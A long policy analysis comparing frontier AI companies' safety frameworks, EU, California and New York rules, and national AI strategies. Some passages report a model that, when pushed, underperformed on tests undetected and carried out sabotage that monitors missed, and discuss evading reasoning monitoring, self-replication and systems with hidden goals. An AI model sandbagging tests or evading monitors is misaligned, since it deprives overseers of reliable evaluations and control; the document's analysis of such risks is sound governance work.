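Anthropic already regularly assesses the risk of catastrophic sabotage in its Risk Reports, and rates it "very low (though not negligible)". It expects the first arguments for safety to be simple, because they can rely on the model being incapable of serious sabotage. Later arguments will need evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive, along with monitoring and limits on the model's access.

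Google's threshold is the Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out relevant facts about its surroundings. A model reaches it when Google cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. Google would then assess the risk periodically and, if necessary, add protections such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the definition vague and points out that Google doesn't say which tests would determine whether a model has reached the level. It also describes this as arguably the most important Tracked level to get right.

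OpenAI lists four relevant abilities as Research Categories: acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming on tests, surviving and replicating independently, and undermining safeguards. None of them has a threshold. At the High level, only cyberattack capability requires safeguards against misalignment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, gives this as a reason for concern about the thresholds. OpenAI mentions requiring a report on misalignment for any High model that can act independently for long enough, but only as a possible response.

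Astra shows why thresholds for these abilities could be useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules in ordinary tests. But when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage that the monitors missed. OpenAI had named these abilities in advance but had not said what level of them would be too high. It applied strong safeguards to Astra because of the model's skill at hacking. A model equally good at hiding its behaviour but worse at hacking could have faced weaker requirements.

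Anthropic and OpenAI have both lowered the status of independent replication in their policies. It was a threshold for stronger safeguards in Anthropic's first policy, but in October 2024 the company made it a checkpoint that called for more testing, having concluded that the level of ability it originally had in mind didn't justify ASL-3. OpenAI lowered its status in April 2025, saying it did not yet understand the threat well enough.

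### Manipulation

Google is the only one of the three with a threshold for manipulation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced it in September 2025. The threshold describes a model that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so add to expected harm at severe scale. Google still calls both the threshold and its assessment of the risk "exploratory", and says it may change them substantially.

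OpenAI's 2023 framework had a Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest, but OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025. It now handles the problem through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI still has to do its part, even if persuasion calls partly for a response from society. Anthropic said in 2025 that it did not understand persuasion well enough to include it, and it has not added a threshold since.

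OpenAI dropped persuasion because it fits poorly with the company's five criteria for tracking a danger. The ability must be measurable, and it must have a plausible route to harm that is severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Mass persuasion could do its damage slowly and in ways that are hard to trace to a model. Requiring that an ability be measurable is practical, since nobody can enforce a threshold without a test. But it leaves out dangers that are hard to measure, which may be the ones where a company most needs extra time.

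### How far the thresholds reach

The table shows the threshold distance for each danger, which is the number of levels beyond current models for which the company has specified at least some safeguards. Google's figures are upper limits because they assume that none of its models has reached these levels.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 1 | 0 (Critical has no specified safeguards) | At most 2 (one Tracked level) |
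| Cyberattack | No threshold | 0 (Critical reached, nothing above it) | At most 1 |
| Automated AI research | 1 | 1 (security only) | At most 2 |
| Misaligned systems | 0 (planned measures already in use) | No threshold | At most 1 (Tracked level) |
| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold since 2025 | At most 1 (exploratory) |

Google's plans are less specific than its numbers suggest. It recommends a degree of security against theft for each Critical level, but against misuse it describes only a process of building safeguards, testing them and reviewing the result. It says it may choose the specific measures when a model reaches the level, because it "cannot always anticipate" what will be appropriate.

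A company can also lower its safeguards after specifying them. OpenAI may do so if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, as long as OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the other developer and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google may accept weaker security if it is at least as strong as the security of other models with similar abilities. These exceptions make sense if a dangerous ability is already freely available, but they also let the least careful developer influence how much protection the others provide.

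### Why Anthropic stopped defining safety levels

Anthropic originally planned to define a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own list of safeguards. In 2023 it described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It later explained that this was intentional, because it wanted to wait until it better understood what such models would be like. In March 2025 it was still promising details of ASL-4 "in a future update", though it had said that ASL-4 security should prevent theft by states, which could generously be counted as a partial specification. ASL-4 was still largely undefined in February 2026, when Anthropic stopped using the levels to plan for future models after 29 months.

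At the end of March 2025, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define each level's tests in advance. Under that promise, the tests for ASL-4 would have been due by the time the company activated ASL-3 in May.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

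Anthropic also doubted that one company could build the strongest safeguards alone. RAND describes its highest level of security, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that governments would help by the time models became this dangerous, but governments had moved slowly. It considered making its own higher levels easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

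Anthropic now asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe, and says which people or systems the argument has to cover. For example, a developer automating research should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, could not use the models to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't prescribe the controls, because "we cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on the tests that will show a model has crossed a threshold or the protections it will then need.

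This is a more honest description of what the company knows, and a goal like this can stay useful when the technology changes. But it is less useful for preparing early, because engineers can start work on a list of controls straight away, whereas someone who has to argue that a system is safe must first decide what to build. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may also disagree about what counts as a good argument, and it would like independent bodies, probably with government backing, to judge.

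### Anthropic's dated plan

Some of the detail that Anthropic removed from its thresholds has reappeared in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety projects with target dates. Anthropic describes the goals as public targets that it will grade itself on, and says it will try not to weaken them just because it can't meet them. The table shows the goals and their status on 19 October 2026. The earliest goals come from *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of the original wording.

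| Goal | Target date | State on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met |
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| First phase of a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
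| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Met, according to an update of 8 July |
| Systematic checks that models follow Anthropic's published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Automated attacks on its own safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Proposal on outside evaluators working inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| Automated investigation of misuse | 1 January 2027 | Open |
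| Central records and AI monitoring of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Policy options for controlling the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open |
| Broad improvements to security | 1 July 2027 | Open |

The goal that Anthropic met early is the most impressive result. Anthropic wanted an automated system that could find ways past its biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding them. It compared the system with the bounty entries on 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and matched it in the other. It took one to two days, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of succeeding, but finished almost three months ahead of its target. The company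 judged the result itself, but it had published the standard in February, which made the standard harder to adjust afterwards.

In May Anthropic postponed the first phase of the secure research environment by four and a half months to move staff to its broader security work. At the time it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes and listed the controls it would need, but had done little on physical security.

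Anthropic no longer has a dated goal for alignment, though it has promised to publish more of its thinking on alignment goals. It kept its principles public and made interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, an important part of its assessments, but it tested its safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking its training data against the principles, after the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed.

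Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027", and expects to have met most of its goals by then. The broad security improvements are due in July 2027, when Anthropic aims to have finished a strong majority of them. If automated research arrived in February, the company could face its highest threshold about five months before that deadline. Outsiders cannot judge how serious this gap would be, because the public version leaves out details of the planned protections.

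The plan also covers a shorter period than it did. When Anthropic published the 5 May 2026 version, the furthest target, 1 July 2027, was almost 14 months away. In October that was still the furthest target, just over eight months away, and the two new goals were both due within three months. The section on expected abilities still listed help with novel weapons among advances possible "in the next few months", in the same words as in May.

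Anthropic hopes other developers will publish their own roadmaps. OpenAI and Google set no dates in their frameworks for having the next level's safeguards ready. In August 2026 OpenAI described work on isolating its research systems, monitoring its models and improving their alignment, but gave no deadline for finishing any of it.

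## What laws and official codes require

Of the main official texts, only the European Union's code of practice requires companies to forecast. Companies that sign it must estimate when they will have a model that passes the next level of danger. California and New York require yearly reviews and regular reports but let each company decide how far ahead to look. China has announced legislation and safety standards without giving dates.

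### How the EU's rules apply

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) makes these general duties specific.

Signing the Code is voluntary. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter, reported 29 signatories in February 2026, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. For signatories, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. Enforcement was due to begin in August 2026, a year after the duties took effect, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*.

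### The duty to forecast

Under the Code, a company divides each major risk into tiers, which work like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. The company describes in general terms the safeguards it would need at each tier. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached.

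For example, a company whose best model is at Tier 2 for cyberattack has to estimate when it will have a Tier 3 model. It makes a separate estimate for each risk. Each estimate is based on when the company will have the model, so it also covers the period before release, when thieves could already steal the model.

The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The company may draw on surveys or on forecasts it makes jointly with other developers. It must also use its best efforts to gather relevant information from how its released models behave and how people use them.

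A measurable tier makes such an estimate fairly easy to produce. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that must comply with the Code, includes a sample tier from an earlier draft. A model reaches this tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Suppose a company's best model can solve two-hour challenges at that rate, and the length it can handle doubles every six months. Reaching eight hours takes two doublings, so the company would expect to reach the tier in 12 months, or in eight months if the length doubles every four. The company could report a range of 8 to 12 months and explain that it assumes the trend will continue.

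A probability distribution would be more useful for planning. Suppose the company estimates a 10 percent chance of reaching the tier within six months and a 50 percent chance within 12, and that it needs eight months to build the safeguards. If it starts now, the chance that a model reaches the tier before the safeguards are ready is between 10 and 50 percent. If it waits four months because the middle estimate is still a year away, that chance rises to 50 percent.

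Under the Code, if a company can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, it must take steps to keep them acceptable before it goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. The Code doesn't define "soon", and none of its ten commitments requires an estimate of how long the next tier's safeguards will take to build. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these rules, may therefore know when a company expects the risks to become unacceptable but not whether the safeguards can be ready by then.

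The forecast also extends only to the next tier, and the company decides where that tier lies. If a company spaces its tiers closely, it might never have to look more than a few months ahead. It could also set the next tier very high, forecast a distant date for it, and still develop dangerous abilities before reaching it.

The Code sets no specific penalty for a wrong forecast, and it treats information about a company's future plans as subject to change. This is sensible, since a company that feared punishment for a wrong date would probably give a range too wide to be useful. But the Code also doesn't require companies to score their old forecasts. The AI Office could score them itself, because it receives every version of the framework with a changelog explaining what the company changed and why.

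### What regulators and the public see

A signatory must approve its framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of approving it. The office may therefore have only a week to read it before the release. The signatory can submit the Model Report, a detailed safety report on that model, on release day. If the AI Office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith, it may accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one.

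The public sees less, because companies have to publish a summary of the framework only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may also remove sensitive commercial information, and a company could argue that this includes the expected date of its next big advance.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary issued in May 2026, gives no date for reaching any tier, though OpenAI may have given one to the AI Office. Anthropic's safety roadmap comes closer to a public estimate by calling automated research plausible as soon as early 2027, but the roadmap is part of the company's own policy and covers only some of the risks in the Code.

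The summary includes three tiers for loss of control that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lacks, though OpenAI describes most of them as exploratory. A Tier 2 model does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model surpasses the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably show whether it is evading human control. But the summary doesn't match particular safeguards to these tiers, so it adds nothing to the threshold distance that outsiders can measure.

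The summary has no tiers for manipulation. The Code requires tiers for four risks, including manipulation, though it allows companies to use other criteria for some other risks. OpenAI considers monitoring a model after release more useful for manipulation than testing it beforehand. That may be true, but relying on monitoring would also leave OpenAI without a next tier to forecast.

The Code could close one gap in OpenAI's policy. The summary defines Tier 3 for cyberattack in almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level, which OpenAI said its Astra model had reached by September 2026. The May text has no tier above that. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI now needs a fourth tier.

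### Reviews and tests under the Code

A company must assess at least every 12 months whether its framework suits how it expects to develop and release models over the next 12 months. It must do the assessment early if it has reason to think the framework will become inadequate, for example because a model is likely to gain materially different abilities. It can't wait until an ability appears if it could reasonably have expected it.

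For its most capable models on the market, a company must also update the Model Report every six months. The report describes how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, how more advanced models may differ, and which new safeguards it plans for them. The company must base the update on a full risk assessment, but may reuse parts of an earlier one that are still appropriate.

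OpenAI's exemptions from this update are looser than those in the Code, which does not exempt small changes in a model's abilities or releases that are only planned.

Between full assessments, companies run lighter tests at trigger points, which they choose and must justify. A trigger can be a date, an amount of computation, a stage of development or a change in what users can do with the model. METR suggests testing whenever effective compute doubles, after each phase of post-training and before giving the model new tools. In a four-month training run with steady computing power, the last three doublings would come after one, two and four months. The last two of those tests would be two months apart, so a cautious company might want to add a limit on the time between tests.

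The Code also requires a safety margin when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements to the model after testing, tests that underestimate the model, and people getting past the safeguards. The Code gives no figure, and companies would struggle to supply one, as Anthropic struggled with its sixfold buffer. But they must at least explain their margins to the AI Office.

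### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). It requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year to publish a framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). They have 30 days to publish and justify any material change, so the public may learn of a weaker threshold a month after a company adopts it.

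The law requires a framework to describe how the company defines its thresholds, but it does not require any threshold to be beyond what the company's current models can do. A company could comply even if its models passed the framework's highest threshold last year, as long as it still explained how it handles the risks. The law also does not require companies to estimate when a model will reach a threshold.

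SB 53 could help most with models that companies use internally before releasing them, because the state could learn of risks before a release. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. But a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing, and the law doesn't say how often developers must make the assessments. The summaries are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

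New York's RAISE Act follows much the same schedule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* postponed the Act's start from about March 2026 (90 days after enactment) to 1 January 2027.

New York gives its regulator more control. A developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office may pass the summaries to other government bodies, a power that SB 53 expressly grants only for incident reports and reports from employees. The office can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could probably ask for forecasts like the EU's without a new law.

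The table compares the main provisions.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework review | Every 12 months, or earlier if circumstances change | At least once a year | At least once a year |
| Framework changes | Full text to the AI Office within 5 business days; public summary where necessary | Public within 30 days | Public within 30 days |
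| Regular reports | Updated Model Report every 6 months, with exceptions | Internal-use summaries every 3 months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Internal-use summaries every 3 months, or on a schedule the office accepts |
| Tests during development | At trigger points the company chooses | No set schedule | No set schedule |
| Tiers beyond current models | At least one | No minimum | No minimum |
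| Forecast of the next tier | Yes | No | No |
| Computation limit | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Official advice on updating the law | No fixed schedule in the Code | Yearly, from 1 January 2027 | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |

### Why the computation limits age

All these rules cover models based on how much computation was used to train them. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations covered every frontier model in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Both states count computation from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

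A fixed limit is easy to apply, and a developer can usually tell before training whether a model will exceed it. But as algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach the same ability. If efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, a model that needs C operations today will need only

C / aᵗ

operations after t years. Anthropic's illustrative example has efficiency tripling every year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. After about 25 months, it will fall below the EU's limit too. A developer could then build a model as dangerous as one that the law covers today without reaching either limit.

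As developers use more computation, the limits also begin to cover models that are behind the frontier. If developers triple the computation they use each year, a company that trains with 10²⁵ operations today will reach 10²⁶ in the same 25 months. The law will then treat its model as a frontier model, even though it may be well behind the leading ones. In California and New York, the revenue test spares smaller companies most of the extra duties, but a small company with an unusually efficient method could build a very capable model. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

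The limits also leave out computation used after training. A developer may make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer, without adding to the total that the state laws count.

The EU can adapt faster than the two states. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can change the limit through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It can also designate a model as a systemic risk for other reasons, such as the model's autonomy or use of tools. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the EU's Joint Research Centre coordinated outside experts to develop methods for making such decisions (JRC, 2025).

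In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can adopt them. Even if legislators acted on the first recommendations in 2027, an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. With efficiency tripling every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when SB 53 took effect would by then need about a ninth as many. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have let a state agency update the definition from 2027, according to a California Assembly analysis.

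New York's office will recommend updates every year starting in 2028. It can write rules to implement the law, but the 10²⁶ limit is in the statute, so changing it would also require a new law.

### China's planned rules

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024 and revised in 2025, offers guidance on risks and countermeasures but does not require companies to conduct reviews on a schedule. On 31 July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said it would speed up work on an AI law, as reported in 钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*.

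On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the agency, again addressed the subject, calling for countries to develop safety standards together and cooperate more closely on reporting vulnerabilities, warning of risks and responding to incidents, according to 东方财富网's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对 共研安全治理标准* (2026). AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated summary of press reports, describes plans for standards covering the whole life of an AI system, with regular reviews and updates when rules become outdated. The summary gives no interval for the reviews and no date for the standards, so nobody can measure how far ahead the rules look until China publishes them.

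### What depends on enforcement

The legal texts set deadlines for reviews and reports, but how much warning these give depends on what regulators accept. OpenAI's Astra is an early test for the AI Office. OpenAI already had a model at the High level in cyberattack, so a framework from May should have estimated when OpenAI would reach the next tier. By early August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached it. The AI Office can check whether the estimate allowed for this and, if so, whether OpenAI prepared in time.

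The AI Office has begun to explain how it interprets the Code, including the clauses that let a company move ahead when a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). If the office holds to that view, it will limit the least careful developer's influence on other companies.

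California and New York can fine a company for breaking its own framework. This makes existing promises more binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a specific safeguard for a future model is easier to enforce than a general intention. The fines are small relative to these companies' revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to be required to have a framework. New York can charge up to $3 million for repeat violations.

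The state laws may also not last in their present form. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". Cooley reports that by March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override such laws. If Congress does so without adopting similar duties, companies could lose their legal obligation to review their frameworks before the yearly reviews have had much chance to work.

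## How far national AI strategies plan

China has set AI targets for 2035 and Britain for 2030, while the furthest deadline in Anthropic's safety roadmap is July 2027. But the governments' targets mostly concern AI use, the number of workers trained to use AI and national computing power, rather than what AI will be able to do.

### What each government has promised

The United States has the shortest timetable. In the release announcing *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House promised more than 90 federal actions "in the coming weeks and months". The plan warns that the most powerful models may soon pose new national security risks, including in cyberattacks and weapons development. It sets no capability thresholds like the companies' and no target year like China's or Britain's.

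The government has since added to the plan without replacing it. Its official AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, still presents the 2025 document and also lists later executive orders, including a June 2026 order on advanced AI.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Researchers normally use the new term for a system that far surpasses people at almost everything, but the order applies it to AI in general. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Without a definition, the new name doesn't show what the government expects AI to do.

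Within a week Trump had also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with members including Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*), so a longer-term American strategy may take some time.

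Britain's plan dates from January 2025 and runs to 2030. By 2030 the government wants to expand public computing capacity twentyfold and train 10 million workers in AI skills. Its progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), counts 38 of the 50 promised actions as met. Companies working with the government had by then delivered just over a million AI courses. Even if every course went to a different worker, that would leave about nine million people to train by the end of 2030, or about 1.8 million a year.

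China's State Council, the central government, published its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* in August 2025. Under the initiative, usually called AI Plus, the State Council wants adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 it wants China to have "fully entered the new intelligent economy and smart society development stage". It made the National Development and Reform Commission responsible for coordination but set no date for reviewing the targets. Officials have since written plans for individual sectors, such as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, which provides for 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

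The European Union also plans to build more computing power. It has set up a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres, according to Zhou Li's (2026) overview, *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From Technological Change to Global Governance"). Zhou reports that only 13 percent of EU companies use AI. The EU asks for forecasts of dangerous abilities in a separate document, its code of practice for AI companies.

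| | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main plan | July 2025 | January 2025 | August 2025 |
| Latest target year | None | 2030 | 2035 |
| Subject of the main targets | Innovation, infrastructure, diplomacy and security | Public computing power and skills | Adoption across the economy |
| Updates since | Separate executive orders | Progress report after one year | Plans for individual sectors |
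| Future abilities in the plan | General warnings about cyberattack and weapons | None in the 2030 targets | None |

The British and Chinese targets mention no level of AI ability, but both governments appear to assume one. The UK government wants to "ensure AI boosts jobs and growth while helping workers to adapt", which only makes sense if AI leaves enough work for people to adapt to. China's State Council describes the future economy as one of "human-computer coordination", in which people presumably still do much of the work. Both assumptions may be right, but neither government says how it would change its targets if they were wrong. Britain at least has a new Future of Work Unit to advise ministers on when they need new policies.

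### Britain's five scenarios

British officials have considered different levels of AI ability, but in a separate exercise. In 2023, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers, wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030. It published them in April 2025 as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*.

It began with five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how safe it would be, and described two extreme outcomes for each. That gave 32 possible combinations. The team removed the implausible ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

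In June 2026, GO-Science replaced the scenarios with five entirely rewritten ones in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). As one reason for the update, it cites METR's estimate of the length of software task that AI can complete about half the time, which rose 180-fold, from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption, few job losses, and defences that contain most harms |
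| Open Frontier | The same | Freely downloadable models nearly match the best closed ones, and misuse is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | Can do most tasks of a remote worker | People still oversee most tasks, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | The same, from 2029 | AI displaces many office workers, and most of the profits go overseas |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, from 2029 | Countries race, neglect safety, and give systems with hidden goals control over critical infrastructure |

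GO-Science intends these scenarios for testing policies and does not estimate how likely each one is. It also leaves out any UK government response, so that departments can test different policies against the same scenario.

The target of training 10 million workers shows how such a test might work. In Slow Burn, many office workers spend their days managing AI agents, so a course in AI skills would probably help them. In Transformation Economy, AI takes over much of the work itself, and the same course might prepare people for jobs that are about to disappear. A minister planning for both futures would still offer the training, but also prepare income support and retraining for other occupations.

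GO-Science says departments across government used its first set of scenarios to test their policies, but the main AI plan shows little sign of this. The January 2026 progress report's chapter on computing power, skills and safety does not mention the scenarios, and the government gives a single figure for each of its 2030 targets. The new set of scenarios came out five months after that report, so the next update will be a better test of whether ministers use them.

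The scenarios may also cover too narrow a range. Even in Take-Off, the fastest, AI does not surpass experts in all areas until 2029. Automated research, which Anthropic considers plausible as soon as early 2027, could make this happen sooner. A department that planned for nothing faster than Take-Off might therefore prepare too late.

### China's targets if progress speeds up

AI Plus has the most distant target year of these plans, which leaves the most time for faster progress to disrupt it, for example if AI reaches the level described in Take-Off by 2029.

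China would probably still meet its adoption targets, because better and cheaper agents are easier to sell. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users grows at a steady rate. That ratio is 2.3 at 70 percent adoption (70/30) and 9 at 90 percent (90/10), so to meet both targets exactly, China would need it to grow 3.9-fold in three years, or about 57 percent a year. If adoption moved along the curve twice as fast after 2027, China would reach 90 percent in the middle of 2029, 18 months early. It would then have no numerical adoption target left, because its goal for 2035 has no figure.

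In practice the effect might be smaller. The State Council counts AI-powered phones, computers and cars as smart devices, and people don't replace their cars sooner just because AI models improve.

Meeting these targets would show little about how much AI has changed China's economy, because an agent that books train tickets presumably counts the same as one that runs a factory. If agents that run factories arrive in 2029, the economy will be very different at 90 percent than it would be without them.

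The table compares the main goals in AI Plus.

| Goal | Target year | If progress is much faster |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption above 70 and then 90 percent | 2027 and 2030 | Probably survives, but describes less of what matters |
| More computing power, AI chips and a national computing network | None | Survives, and demand probably rises |
| AI education at every level | None | General education survives, but specific skills may go out of date |
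| Agents in jobs with labour shortages or high risks | None | Too narrow, because agents could do most office work as well |
| An economy of "human-computer coordination" | 2035 | May fail, because people may no longer be needed for most tasks |
| Monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response | None | Survives, but officials need it much sooner |

The goals for work are the most vulnerable to advances in AI. The State Council promotes agents for "positions subject to labor shortages and high-risk environments", where they would compete with few people. It also wants AI to create jobs, and plans to steer investment towards fields that create many. This is reasonable while AI can do only part of most jobs, but if agents could do nearly everything an office worker does, they might fill most of the new office jobs this investment creates.

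China's State Council set a date for its target on how many people should use AI agents, but none for when systems for monitoring AI and responding to emergencies should be ready. China would need these systems in almost any future, and most urgently if AI advances quickly. The State Council could set a deadline for them without predicting AI's abilities.

### Power lines take longer than models

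Governments have good reason to plan so far ahead, because power stations, chip plants and training programmes take years to build, and a government that waits until it knows what AI can do will build them too late. Zhou writes that connecting a large computing project to Britain's electricity grid takes three to eight years. A developer who wanted a connection in 2030 would have to apply between 2022 and 2027. OpenAI had planned to install between 8,000 and 31,000 AI chips at a site in north-east England. It paused the project in April 2026, partly because of delays in connecting to the grid and partly because industrial electricity costs about four times as much in Britain as in the United States or Finland.

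Data centres' demand for electricity also grows much faster than the grid. Zhou cites a forecast by the research company Gartner that data centres worldwide would use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, up 26 percent from 2025.

A long-term target can become outdated even when it concerns something physical. Britain's target of expanding public computing twentyfold from 2025 to 2030 requires growth of about 82 percent a year. But in Anthropic's illustrative example, developers triple the computation they use every year, which would multiply it by 243 (3⁵) over five years. At that rate, Britain could meet its target in full and still have only about a twelfth as much public capacity, relative to what the leading developers use, as it had in 2025. The expansion would greatly help university researchers, but it wouldn't let the state keep up with the companies.

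Slower progress could disrupt these plans too. In Slow Burn, an AI market correction in 2028 bankrupts many start-ups and holds back growth. A government that had committed to the largest possible expansion might then own computing centres nobody needed.

Critics of long horizons worry more about acceleration. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* urges heads of government to prepare for a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, compressing years of progress into months or less. It points out that Anthropic's models completed 26 percent of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier. If this loop began in 2028, a strategy that assumed steady progress to 2030 would be wrong for most of its remaining term.

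Officials have misjudged AI's importance before. When the Chinese government launched its Internet Plus strategy in 2015, AI was only the eleventh item under it, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Ten years later, the government gave AI its own strategy. Officials in 2015 could hardly have foreseen this, but they could have planned, with little downside, to reassess AI's importance after two or three years.

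I find the defence convincing for grid connections and power stations, but much less so for policies on jobs and safety. A power line is useful whether the data centre it supplies runs 2026 models or much better ones, and other industries can use the electricity if AI falls short of expectations. A policy on which jobs AI will leave to people depends directly on what AI can do. A government can therefore secure sites and electricity years ahead, buy chips later, and revisit its employment and safety policies every few months.

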